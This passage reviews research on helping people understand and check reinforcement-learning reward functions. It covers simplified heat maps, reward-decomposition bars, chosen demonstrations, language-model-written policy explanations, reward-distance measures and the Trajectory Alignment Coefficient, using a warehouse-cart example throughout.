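Sanneman and colleagues predicted that people would understand less as distortion rose and report more workload as complexity rose. They tested this in two online experiments, one with grids and one with colours. Fifty-one people completed the first and 47 the second. After removing incomplete responses and people who failed attention checks, the researchers analysed data from 45 people in each.

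In the grid experiment, each square of a 5 × 5 grid had a reward between −1 and +1. Every participant saw two reward functions. In the "Manhattan" grid, one square was worth +1 and the reward fell by 0.33 with each step away from it, so neighbouring squares had similar values. The other grid had random rewards.

The colour experiment used 122 colours from a survey of colour naming and two reward functions, both based on how much blue a colour contained. In the first, the reward equalled the amount of blue. In the second, the researchers divided the blue scale into eight bins and gave the bins scrambled rewards, so two almost identical colours could be worth 0.5 and −0.5.

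A well-made map has less distortion when it has more regions, so the effects of distortion and the number of regions are hard to separate. The researchers therefore also made maps whose regions were good at predicting something other than reward. Some grid maps grouped squares by column or row, and some colour maps grouped colours by redness. One colour map had two regions with average rewards of 0.43 and 0.47. It was as complex as a useful two-region map but gave the reader almost no information about reward.

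Each reward function had 15 possible maps, with between one and eight regions. Each participant saw one of them, so about three people saw each map. Participants ranked squares or colours by importance, chose a route from a start square to a goal, and filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire. The heat map stayed in view for the ranking and the route, so the tests did not depend on memory.

The route had to be one of the shortest from corner to corner of the 5 × 5 grid, covering nine squares. There are only 70 such routes, and pilot studies had shown that people could find the best one. The rule also prevented the kind of mistake the experts made in the Hungry-Thirsty study, because no route could collect the same reward twice.

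### What people learned from the maps

The table shows Spearman correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and measure how closely participants' ranking on one quantity matches their ranking on another.

| | Random grid | Manhattan grid | Colours, smooth reward | Colours, scrambled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.83 | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Distortion and best demonstration | −0.68 | −0.63 | Not significant | Not significant |
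| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |

In the grids, people with less distorted maps did better on both tests. The very strong correlations with feature ranking are partly built into the task, because people were copying an order from a map in front of them, and a map with a single region has no order to copy. A correlation of −0.97 shows that participants read the maps consistently, but it gives little evidence of whether they could use what they read.

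The route test is better evidence. Sanneman and colleagues fitted a line to the results from both grids, allowing for each person having answered twice. At zero distortion, the line gives a best-demonstration score of 1.02, effectively perfect, so members of the public could use an accurate heat map to find the best behaviour, at least in a grid this small. A map with one region would have a distortion of about 0.23 in the Manhattan grid, for which the line gives a score of roughly 0.5. People score about the same with no useful information, so only scores above that level show that a map helped.

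The feature-ranking scores are harder to explain. Even at zero distortion, the fitted line gives only 0.35 out of 1, close to what someone would score by getting half the pairs right. But people who chose nearly perfect routes are very unlikely to have been guessing. The wording of the question may have caused the low scores, since it asked for "importance", and the sample answer treated large penalties as no less important than large rewards. If people ranked the squares by the size of the reward or penalty and the scoring went by value from highest to lowest, or the other way round, even a flawless answer for the Manhattan grid would score below 0.5. Sanneman and colleagues don't discuss the low scores. The scores still correlate with distortion, but they are a poor guide to how much people understood.

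The researchers also suggest that grouping may work better for smooth reward functions than for irregular ones, because distortion and feature ranking were more closely related in the Manhattan grid and in the smooth version of the colour task. This evidence is weak, because the two colour correlations, −0.47 and −0.40, are nearly the same, and a stronger correlation doesn't mean that people understood more. A simpler argument for the same conclusion is that a few regions can cover the grid with little error when neighbouring squares have similar rewards.

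### A heat map in the wrong place

In the colour task, distortion had no significant relationship with the routes people chose. Sanneman and colleagues offer two explanations. Some participants with uninformative maps guessed the best route by luck, and the heat map was shown apart from the route. In the grid experiment, the map showed the squares people had to cross. In the colour experiment, it covered a chart of all 122 colours, while the route ran through a separate grid of coloured samples. To find a sample's value, people had to locate its colour on the chart, read the value of that region and apply it to the route. They also had to tell similar shades apart.

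Luck can explain why people did well with bad maps, but not why they did badly with good ones. With an undistorted map, the fitted line is at only 0.73 for the colour task, compared with 1.02 for the grids. That gap fits the second explanation, that people lost accuracy in going from the chart to a route.

The experiments did not test this directly. The two tasks used different participants and differed in many ways besides the position of the map, including the number of items to tell apart. A direct test would keep the colour task and print each sample's value on the sample itself for half of the participants. Without such a test, the advice to draw the reward where the agent will act is plausible but unproven. For a cart, that would mean colouring the floor plan instead of giving the designer a table of floor types and their rewards.

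Feature ranking still worked in the colour task, although less well than in the grids. People could rank the colours but fail to use the ranking, as one would expect from the factor analysis. These displays would have looked successful in an experiment that tested only colour ranking.

### What more detail costs the reader

The evidence on workload is weaker than the evidence on understanding. Workload was higher with more complex maps in all four cases, but the correlation was significant only in the random grid. The published p-values for the colour task, 0.06 and 0.11, also appear to come from one-sided tests, which count only a correlation in the predicted direction. With 45 people, a two-sided test, which is consistent with the Manhattan result, would give about 0.11 and 0.24.

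The effect of complexity on workload becomes significant in both experiments when Sanneman and colleagues pool each person's two answers and account for some people reporting more workload than others whatever they see. Each additional bit, equivalent to doubling the number of equal regions, added about 34 points to the workload total in the grids and 39 in the colour task. If the total is the sum of six ratings from 0 to 100, as its size suggests, this is a modest increase of about six points per rating.

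Changing the task seems to have raised workload much more than adding detail did. For a map with no complexity, the fitted workload was about 80 in the grids and 156 in the colour task. Adding those 76 points in the grids would take more than two extra bits of complexity, which is nearly the whole range that people saw there. Different people did the two tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that display designers should first put the information in a convenient place and only then think about removing some of it.

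Sanneman and colleagues propose fitting explanations to individual users by deciding how much workload is acceptable, finding the complexity that corresponds to it, and choosing the least distorted map of that complexity. The data don't yet support such precision. Even in the random grid, complexity explained only about 28 per cent of the variation in how people ranked on workload (0.53 squared), and in the other three cases only 3 to 6 per cent. The researchers also note that an explanation could become so simple that it is harder to interpret, so the relationship may not be a straight line.

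Giving people more information doesn't always increase their workload. Sanneman and colleagues review earlier studies of explanations for AI systems, which found that workload rose, fell or hardly changed. When Muslimani and colleagues added an agreement score to a display of reward functions, average workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people taught a robot by choosing between options. They reported significantly less workload when the robot named, in plain language, the feature it was unsure about. A similar explanation did not reduce workload in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, where people had to guide the robot's arm by hand and the physical effort stayed the same.

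These results conflict less than they seem to, because participants rated the effort of different tasks. In the heat-map study, they rated the effort of understanding the values of the squares, so a map with more values took more effort. In the other studies, people had to make a decision or teach a robot, and the added information could replace some of their own thinking. A designer comparing two reward functions may find a detailed display easier overall than a short one that leaves them to work out the rest.

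### From 25 squares to a real reward function

The method behind the heat maps requires a list of every possible input and its reward, which is easy to produce for 25 squares or 122 colours but seldom available in real projects. A driving reward function, for example, may depend on speed, distance, comfort and the positions of other cars, and a flat map cannot show all the combinations. The exact version of the method also slows down as the number of inputs grows, although Sanneman and colleagues expect that newer approximate versions could replace it.

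The researchers also generated the maps from the true reward function. A designer who wrote the function can do the same, but a robot that is still learning what someone wants can map only its current estimate. If that estimate is wrong, an accurate map of it is useful only if the person recognises the error. All the participants took the reward function as given, so none of them had to recognise such an error, decide whether the function was a good one, or repair it.

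The experiments counted every square equally, but a working agent meets some situations far more often than others. Suppose the cart bumps into a person once in 1,000 steps, with a weight of −60, and gets a reward of about zero on the rest. Leaving the bumps off the map would lose only about 0.01 bits of information about the reward, but it would add 3.6 to the distortion. Someone checking for rare and serious faults should therefore choose maps by their distortion, and should probably look at the largest single error as well as the average.

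Newer research supports the idea that people simplify objectives on their own. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) describes experiments in which people learned to reach goals represented by complicated images. It proposes that people gradually replace each image with a simple rule, such as a colour that sets it apart, and that this becomes harder when they have several goals to keep track of. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues asked people to explain why one plan was better than another and found that they left out details in a similar way. Neither study involved reading an agent's reward function, but Krarup and colleagues also extracted the properties that people's simplifications had in common, which could guide software that chooses groups automatically. The information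 bottleneck, by contrast, evaluates groups only by how well they predict the reward, so it can produce a group with no obvious name.

Some researchers object to simplified explanations in principle, because a reader may trust a summary that differs from the system it describes. Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that many AI systems come with no explanation at all. This reply is stronger for an opaque learned model than for a short handwritten reward function, where the exact rule is already available. In that case, a grouped display can introduce the full list without replacing it.

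## Showing the agent's behaviour and the rewards it expects

Policy-space explanations let a designer judge a reward function by the behaviour it leads to. In 2021 Sanneman and Shah predicted that these explanations would work better than lists of features when the reward function and the task are complex. Most of the evidence dates from 2017 to 2022 and comes from driving simulators and small games. More recently, researchers have had language models write the explanations.

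### Splitting the expected return into bars

Many agents choose actions by estimating Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. This single number shows which action the agent prefers, but not why. Reward decomposition divides the reward into types, such as deliveries and bumps, and has the agent learn a separate estimate for each type c:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

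After each step, training moves every estimate towards the reward of its own type plus the discounted estimate for the next step:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q_c(s, a) + α[R_c(s, a) + γQ_c(s′, a′)]

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the agent takes there. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, so the split leaves its objective unchanged. The display shows each Q_c as a bar, grouped by possible action. Researchers originally used the split to speed up learning.

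Suppose the warehouse cart, with its first weights of +1 per parcel and −5 per bump, picks a route at the start of a shift and keeps to it.

| Route | Deliveries bar | Bumps bar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the packing area | +20 | −10 | +10 |
| Around the packing area | +8 | 0 | +8 |

The bars show that the cart takes the route through the packing area even though its own estimate includes two bumps. This fault wasn't visible in the list of weights.

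However, the bars are estimates, and the agent may have learned them badly. If the cart overestimated the risk and the bumps bar showed −13, the total for the packing area would fall to +7 and the cart would go around. The cart would then look careful even though its reward function favours running into people.

### The tank game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars with 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. They built a simple game in which an agent controls a tank and each turn must attack an object in one of four quadrants. The agent gains points for harming enemies and loses points for harm to itself or its allies. It learned six types of reward: damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. The display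 had 24 bars, one for each type of reward for each of the four possible targets.

The researchers compared the bars with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the agent's input that most affect its estimates. The software made the maps by altering one object at a time and measuring how much each bar changed. For example, it turned a friend into an enemy or changed an object's health by 30 per cent. The objects with the largest effect appeared brightest.

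Four groups of about 30 people saw the maps, the bars, both or neither. Everyone followed the same 14 decisions. At each one, they predicted the target and gave a reason, then saw the agent's choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made decisions.

The researchers used these descriptions to score each person's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the agent works. Four basic ideas earned 25 points each: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies in preference to friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Subtler observations earned 5 or 10 extra points. The researchers deducted up to 15 points for mistakes, such as saying that the tank tried to preserve itself.

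### Why only the combination beat the control

People who saw both displays scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005), by about 23 points when calculated from the published statistics. Neither display produced a significant improvement on its own, but either may still have helped. Scores within these groups had a standard deviation of about 31 points, so a comparison of two groups of 30 would usually miss a 10-point improvement.

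When the groups are pooled, the 62 people who saw bars, with or without maps, scored significantly higher than the 62 who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps was not significant (p = 0.086). The simplest interpretation is that both displays helped somewhat, but only their combined effect was large enough to detect in groups of this size.

The two displays also seem to have taught people different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps. But the tutorial introduced the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", which nearly states an answer worth 25 points. That answer alone accounts for a difference of about 10 points between the average scores of people who saw bars and people who didn't.

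*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the experiment, reports that people in the combined group could see four rows of saliency maps, while the maps-only group saw one. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of combining displays from the benefit of more detailed maps.

### Describing the agent and predicting its actions

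People who described the agent better did not consistently predict it better. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both displays had the lowest accuracy and the group with no explanation had the highest. The group with both displays also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. People who saw bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only maps. No group's predictions improved over the session.

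The bars seemed most useful when the agent's priorities were unusual. The agent ignored enemy tanks whenever it had another enemy to attack, even if a tank was threatening a friendly city. Few people expected this, and 68 per cent of those who correctly predicted one such decision had seen the bars. The agent probably behaved this way because none of the six reward types covers tanks.

At another decision, everyone in the bars-only group was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people needed the maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered. The bars may also have drawn attention away from the game. People in that group often tried to guess what the next set of bars would look like and referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group.

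The bars also revealed a fault in the agent's learning. Those for harm to friends were often strongly negative even when the agent was considering an attack on an enemy. During training, the agent had sometimes chosen targets at random to explore, and some were friends. Its estimates still included the penalty for such attacks after the exploration had stopped. Only eight people noticed this problem, which the researchers called "paranoia", and all eight had seen the bars. A designer who saw them could easily blame the reward function for a problem that came from the learning algorithm.

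### Asking people what the agent prioritises

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports a later pair of experiments that asked people which of two reward types an agent prioritised. The researchers analysed answers from 127 people who judged simulated cars and 159 who judged agents playing Pacman. Some participants saw still images with reward bars, and others saw short videos without them. The researchers chose which moments to show either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that looks for states where the choice of action greatly affects the expected return.

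Bars showing the rewards an agent expected helped people in both experiments, but choosing moments with HIGHLIGHTS improved the videos only in Pacman. One car earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People identified its priorities 55 per cent of the time when they saw bars for the HIGHLIGHTS moments and 26 per cent of the time when they saw videos of the same moments. The bars did not make people more confident or satisfied than the HIGHLIGHTS videos did.

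In the Pacman experiment, the agent's priorities did not match the sizes of the rewards. A normal pill was worth 1, a power pill 5 and a ghost between 20 and 160, but an agent trained on these rewards still concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them. Septon and colleagues therefore set the test's correct answers by watching the agents play and inspecting their Q-values, which the bars also display. A participant could answer every question correctly and still rank the rewards in reverse order.

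### Choosing demonstrations that reveal the objective

Reward bars only work for an agent that learned with separate reward types, whereas a demonstration needs only the agent's behaviour. However, much behaviour reveals little about the reward function. For example, an aggressive car and a cautious one both stay in their lane at the speed limit on an empty motorway. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) used software to choose more revealing situations for a simulated self-driving car. The car's reward function had five features, including its distance from another car, its acceleration and its distance from its goal.

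The method turns inverse reinforcement learning around, so that a person infers the robot's weights from its behaviour. It works as follows:

1. Sample many candidate sets of weights and treat them all as equally likely at first.
2. Work out the best trajectory under each candidate in each available situation. Huang and colleagues used 21,216 traffic situations.
3. Predict how a viewer's beliefs would change after seeing the car's actual trajectory τ, using Bayes' rule: P(w | τ) ∝ P(τ | w)P(w).
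4. Add the situation that most increases the probability of the true weights, and repeat until nothing increases it further or the viewer has ten examples.

Suppose each parcel the cart delivers is worth 1, and the viewer thinks the penalty for a bump could be 5, 8 or 20. The true penalty is 8. As before, the cart delivers 8 parcels with no bumps on a careful shift. On a hasty shift, it has two bumps and delivers 20 parcels, or 40 in a faster warehouse.

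| Bump penalty | Best shift, ordinary warehouse | Best shift, faster warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Hasty | Hasty |
| 8 (true) | Careful | Hasty |
| 20 | Careful | Careful |

A careful shift in the ordinary warehouse rules out a penalty of 5, and a hasty shift in the faster warehouse rules out a penalty of 20. Either demonstration raises the probability of the true penalty from one third to one half, and the two together raise it to 1. A demonstration in an empty warehouse would not rule out any penalty.

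This example assumes an exact viewer, who rejects every candidate reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is not optimal. For such a viewer, a single well-chosen driving example was enough. Real people can't make judgements this precise, so Huang and colleagues also tried five approximate models of the viewer. In some, the viewer keeps a candidate if its best trajectory is close enough to the one shown. In others, the viewer considers a candidate less likely the further its best trajectory is from the one shown. "Close" can mean a similar reward, a similar path or the same manoeuvre. All the models assume that the viewer already knows the relevant features and that the car drives optimally.

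In the test, people watched the chosen examples and then saw six new traffic situations. For each, they picked which of four trajectories they thought best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating counted as positive if they were right and negative if they were wrong. The main experiment had 161 participants after an attention check.

The best approximate model, which kept candidates whose paths looked similar to the one shown, led to better scores than the exact model (p = 0.025). That comparison is biased in the method's favour, because the researchers selected the best of five models using the same data. The model's examples also did not lead to significantly better scores than a set of random situations (p = 0.23).

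People benefited from seeing both possible manoeuvres, but not from simply seeing more examples. Those who saw the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged in front, and they did worse than people who had seen neither manoeuvre. When the researchers added examples to cover every manoeuvre, the method finally beat randomly chosen situations, though only narrowly (p = 0.049, without correction for multiple comparisons). Viewers seem to have learned the car's habits at least as much as its objective, and Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly copy the policy directly.

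### Explanations written by language models

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested plain-language explanations of an agent's actions. They first trained a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, to imitate the agent. For a particular action, they extracted the tests that led to it and had a language model turn them into an explanation. In their simulated search-and-rescue task, if the tests behind a robot's action concern only unexplored rooms, the robot is probably exploring, even if it passes rubble it could clear.

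Twenty-nine people predicted the robot's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction with the tree-based explanation were about 4 times the odds with no explanation, and about 14 times the odds with an explanation that the language model had written from raw examples of the robot's behaviour. Together, these ratios suggest that the explanations from raw examples led to worse predictions than no explanation.

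Participants showed no significant preference for the tree-based explanations over those from raw examples, and they could not reliably spot invented facts. A vote on helpfulness would therefore not have revealed most of the difference between the two methods.

The language model, GPT-4, tended to assume that the robot was clearing rubble and rescuing victims as soon as possible. The researchers checked its explanations in situations where an exploring robot and a rescuing one would take the same action. When the robot was exploring, GPT-4 never identified the strategy from raw examples, but it did so 90 per cent of the time with the decision tree. People can make the same mistake if they assume that an agent has the objective a sensible designer would have given it.

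*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) turned 50 episodes into text and had GPT-4 Turbo summarise the agent's whole policy from them. Among 192 participants, 75.5 per cent preferred the written summary to a HIGHLIGHTS video. But when people had to pick the matching agent from three clips, the summaries gave no significant advantage.

Newer language models would probably write more accurate explanations, but they still couldn't recover details of the reward function that the behaviour doesn't reveal. The method of Zhang and colleagues uses only states and actions. The SySLLM prompt includes a description of the agent's task and the rewards it has collected, so a summary's description of the agent's aims may come from the prompt.

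### Why correct predictions don't prove that people know the objective

A person can correctly predict an agent's action for the wrong reason. At one decision in the tank game, a participant who was shown no explanation predicted the right target, reasoning that it had the lowest health of any enemy, but the agent generally preferred healthy targets.

Someone who can predict an agent's every action may still not know its reward function, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. In the ordinary warehouse, the cart is careful whether the bump penalty is 8 or 20, so someone could watch it for a year, predict its shifts perfectly, and still not know which penalty it had. If the company then bought a faster cart, it would stay careful with the penalty of 20 but become hasty with the penalty of 8. A designer needs to know about this difference before the upgrade, but cannot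 learn about it by predicting the cart's behaviour in the old warehouse.

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) describes two kinds of summary, one for viewers who imitate the agent's behaviour and one for viewers who infer its reward function. The 147 participants then predicted the agent's actions in states that the summary had left out. Both methods can produce the right answer, so a correct prediction doesn't show whether a person imitated the behaviour or inferred the reward function.

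Agents with the same objective can also behave differently. Admoni and colleagues trained two agents to unlock a door in as few steps as possible, but one could see only a 3 × 3 area. This agent succeeded in 77 per cent of episodes, compared with 93 per cent for the other. Its summary described it as following the right-hand wall. A reader of that summary might conclude that the reward function favoured walls, when the agent just had a limited view. Someone who knew the objective perfectly could also mispredict this agent by expecting it to head straight for the key.

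Designers can check some of these possibilities if they have the reward function. They can run the agent and add up the reward of each type that it collects. If the totals differ consistently from the bars, the agent's estimates are wrong. In a small enough task, they can also use value iteration, as Booth and colleagues did, to see what the reward function favours. Neither check shows how the rule would behave in situations the designers have not included.

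## An agreement score and a ranking plot for choosing between reward functions

A designer who cannot predict what behaviour a reward function will lead to can still check it against someone's judgement of recorded behaviour. A domain expert ranks some trajectories from best to worst, and software calculates the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), a score for how closely the reward function's ranking agrees with the expert's. A workshop paper, *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment*, proposed the score and used it to measure misalignment in reward functions that people had designed. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether an alignment summary helps by giving the score to practitioners who had to choose between reward functions.

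### Turning a ranking into a score

The calculation uses pairs of trajectories that the expert has compared. For each pair, the software computes both returns under the reward function and checks which is higher. It then counts agreements and disagreements:

σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that have equal returns but that the expert does not consider equal, and Y₀ is the number that the expert considers equal but that have different returns. Pairs that are tied in both rankings are not counted. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that allows for ties. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means exactly opposite rankings. If there are no ties, the score is the share of pairs in agreement minus the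 share in disagreement, so a score of 0.3 means that the expert and the reward function agree on 65 per cent of pairs.

The warehouse cart example shows how the score changes when one weight changes. The cart's designer ranks the careful shift first, the parked shift second and the hasty shift last. The weight on parcels stays at +1.

| Weight on bumps | Return: careful | Return: parked | Return: hasty | P | Q | X₀ | Score |
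|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.33 |
| −7 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| −10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| −11 | 8 | 0 | −2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The score rises as the penalty grows, so the designer can tell which way to adjust the penalty. The score reaches 1 once the order is right and stays there, even at a weight of −1,000.

The expert can also rank gambles between outcomes. Muslimani and colleagues use a driving example that also appears in Knox's lectures. A successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Most people would put these three outcomes in the same order, so ranking them reveals no problem with the reward function. Adding a gamble does. If a drive succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a crash, its average return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The reward function therefore ranks this gamble above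 staying parked, while a sensible person would rank it below. The three outcomes and the gamble form six pairs, and the two rankings disagree on one of them, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Knox and four co-authors had already used such gambles to examine published reward functions, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They calculate the probability of success p at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

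G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

In the example, p is 5/6, so the reward function favours driving unless the car crashes on more than one trip in six. They convert p to a distance per crash by multiplying the length of a trip by [p/(1 − p) + 0.5], where the 0.5 assumes that a crash happens halfway through a trip. For trips of 10 km, the reward function favours driving unless the car crashes more than once every 55 km on average. None of the nine published reward functions they could analyse required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

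A perfect score wouldn't rule out this kind of fault. If the designer lowered the return for a crash from −50 to −91, the gamble would fall just below staying parked and the score would be 1. But the reward function would still rank driving with a 9.9 per cent chance of a crash above staying parked.

### Why shaping and rescaling leave the score unchanged

Two reward functions can contain different numbers and still describe the same objective, and a useful score should treat them alike. One common source of such differences is potential-based shaping, a method of guiding an agent's learning. The designer gives each state a potential, Φ(s), and adds the discounted change in potential to each reward:

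r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose there is no discounting and the potential rises by 1 with each square nearer to a goal. A step towards the goal then adds 1 to the reward, and a step back subtracts 1. The agent therefore cannot gain by stepping back and approaching again, whereas it could under Knox's imagined reward function, which gave +1 for each approach.

Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel almost completely, because the agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure. If the trajectory never ends and γ is below 1, only the potential of the first state remains:

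G′(τ) = G(τ) − Φ(s₀)

Trajectories that start in the same state all lose the same amount, so their order and the TAC don't change. This also holds for average returns when the starting states come from the same probability distribution.

Without this condition, shaping can reverse the order of two trajectories. Suppose they have returns of 8 and 6 and start in states with potentials of 3 and 0, respectively. Shaping changes the returns to 5 and 6, so the second trajectory now ranks higher. Muslimani and colleagues prove that whenever two start distributions differ, some potential will reverse the order.

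Real episodes also end, and Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a trajectory cut off after T steps keeps an extra term, γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on where the agent finishes. The 2025 study used γ = 0.99 and 200 steps, which leaves about 13 per cent of the final state's potential. Shaping could therefore change the score slightly, even when trajectories share a starting state.

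Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the order again stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward is safe only if all trajectories last equally long, as they do in the endless tasks that the proofs assume. Knox warns that most tasks with a goal or failure state do not meet this condition. For example, if an agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal, adding 1 to every reward makes all routes worth 0, so the agent no longer gains anything by reaching the goal sooner.

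### Measures that need a true reward function

Researchers already had ways to compare reward functions without training agents. These methods do more than compare the numbers, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. For example, weights of +0.01 and −0.05 for the cart are close to −0.01 and +0.05, but the second pair rewards the cart for hitting people.

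The measure that Gleave and colleagues developed, called EPIC, first removes any potential-based shaping from both functions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the rewards they give to the same steps and converts it to a distance:

D = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones. Under certain conditions, a small distance guarantees that an agent trained on one function will lose little return under the other, a guarantee the TAC lacks.

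Later measures address weaknesses in EPIC. To remove the shaping, EPIC must evaluate steps that may be physically impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function is not trained on such steps, so the values it assigns them may be arbitrary. The paper's measure, DARD, uses a model of the environment to keep the steps it evaluates close to possible ones. Skalse and colleagues designed a family of measures that give both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so large distances are informative as well as small ones.

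However, accurate comparisons can take a lot of computation. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that the *STARC* measures rely on estimates of long-run value, which can take about as much computation as training an agent. They add that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable steps between squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their own measure works with samples that lack many of the conceivable steps.

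All these distances compare one reward function with another, so they can show whether a candidate is right only if the other function is the true one. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, therefore recommends them for data sets that include true rewards. A designer who already had the true reward function would seldom need help choosing another. The TAC doesn't require the true reward function, only an expert's comparisons.

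Another approach tests the agent's behaviour and returns a yes or a no. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), Brown, Schneider and colleagues look for a short "driver's test" that an agent passes if its policy is the best possible under the person's reward function. Muslimani and colleagues want a graded score instead, partly because reward functions with the same best policy can rank the other options differently. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user ranks three destinations A, B, C, but the agent has learned the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should, until someone closes the way there, and then it goes to C, the user's last choice. The agent would have passed a check of its best behaviour, but the TAC for the three destinations would have been 0.33.

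### What the ranking plot adds

Because the score does not show which trajectories are out of order, Muslimani and colleagues paired it with a parallel coordinate plot. The plot sets the expert's ranking beside the reward function's and joins each trajectory's two positions with a line. If there are no ties, two lines cross exactly when the rankings disagree about the order of those two trajectories. For the cart's original weights, the line for the hasty shift would climb from last place in the expert's ranking to first in the reward function's, crossing both other lines and showing the designer that the reward function overvalues haste.

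This detail can be more important than the score, because the TAC counts every pair equally. Suppose an expert ranks 12 trajectories, which form 66 pairs. One reward function ranks the expert's worst trajectory first and the other 11 in the correct order. Its ranking differs from the expert's on only 11 pairs, so it scores (55 − 11)/66, or 0.67. Another ranks the best trajectory correctly but shuffles the mediocre ones, and scores 0.5. A designer who relied on the score would choose the first, although an agent trained on it would aim for the worst behaviour. The plot would show that fault as a single line crossing all the others.

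A plot of 12 trajectories can also become crowded. An agreement score of 0.3 corresponds to 23 crossings, and the designer still has to work out which weight causes them.

### The study with 11 practitioners

All 11 participants had done research on reinforcement learning, and about a quarter had used it at work. Sessions lasted about 90 minutes. Participants read the rules of Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world that Booth and colleagues' experts had struggled with, and took a short quiz. All but two early participants also played the game themselves. Everyone then studied a ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, which the researchers presented as a domain expert's work.

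Participants chose between two finished reward functions, each consisting of four numbers. Each person made about four choices in each of three conditions, and could see the ranking and clips throughout. In one condition, they otherwise saw only the two reward functions. In another, they also saw the TAC for each function, and in the third they saw the score and the plot.

To decide which reward function in each pair was better, Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on both, using three learning algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and ten random seeds. Averaging over so many agents guards against the overfitting to one algorithm that Booth and colleagues had found. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on the chosen function spent more steps without hunger, both at the end of training and over training as a whole.

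| Average | Reward functions only | With score | With score and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that were right | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Time taken, probably in seconds | 661 | 334 | 393 |

Both forms of help significantly improved choices and reduced workload. Without help, six of the 11 people did no better than guessing. The time savings looked large but were not significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers make several comparisons.

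In the abstract, Muslimani and colleagues report that the score reduced workload "by 1.5x" and increased success by 41 per cent. Both figures are ratios, which are harder to interpret here than the averages. The 41 per cent increase corresponds to a rise of 28 percentage points in the share of right choices, and a ratio of workloads means little on a scale that starts at 1 rather than 0.

The plot hardly affected the choices. The difference between 0.93 and 0.95 amounts to about one choice in the whole study, and there was little room for improvement. Still, 73 per cent of people preferred the condition that included the plot. One participant said it let them "see exactly which trajectories were aligned vs not". Two people liked the score on its own least, because it compressed too much into one number.

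Three participants chose correctly every time with only the reward functions, and were faster than when they had the score and plot. Six others took longer without the score and plot than with them, and still made worse choices.

### How much of the answer the score contained

Muslimani and colleagues ranked the 12 trajectories by the number of steps the agent had spent without hunger, rather than having a human expert rank them. They then used the same measure to decide which reward function was better. The TAC therefore showed participants how closely each reward function agreed with the measure used to grade their choice, so they could do well just by picking the one with the higher score.

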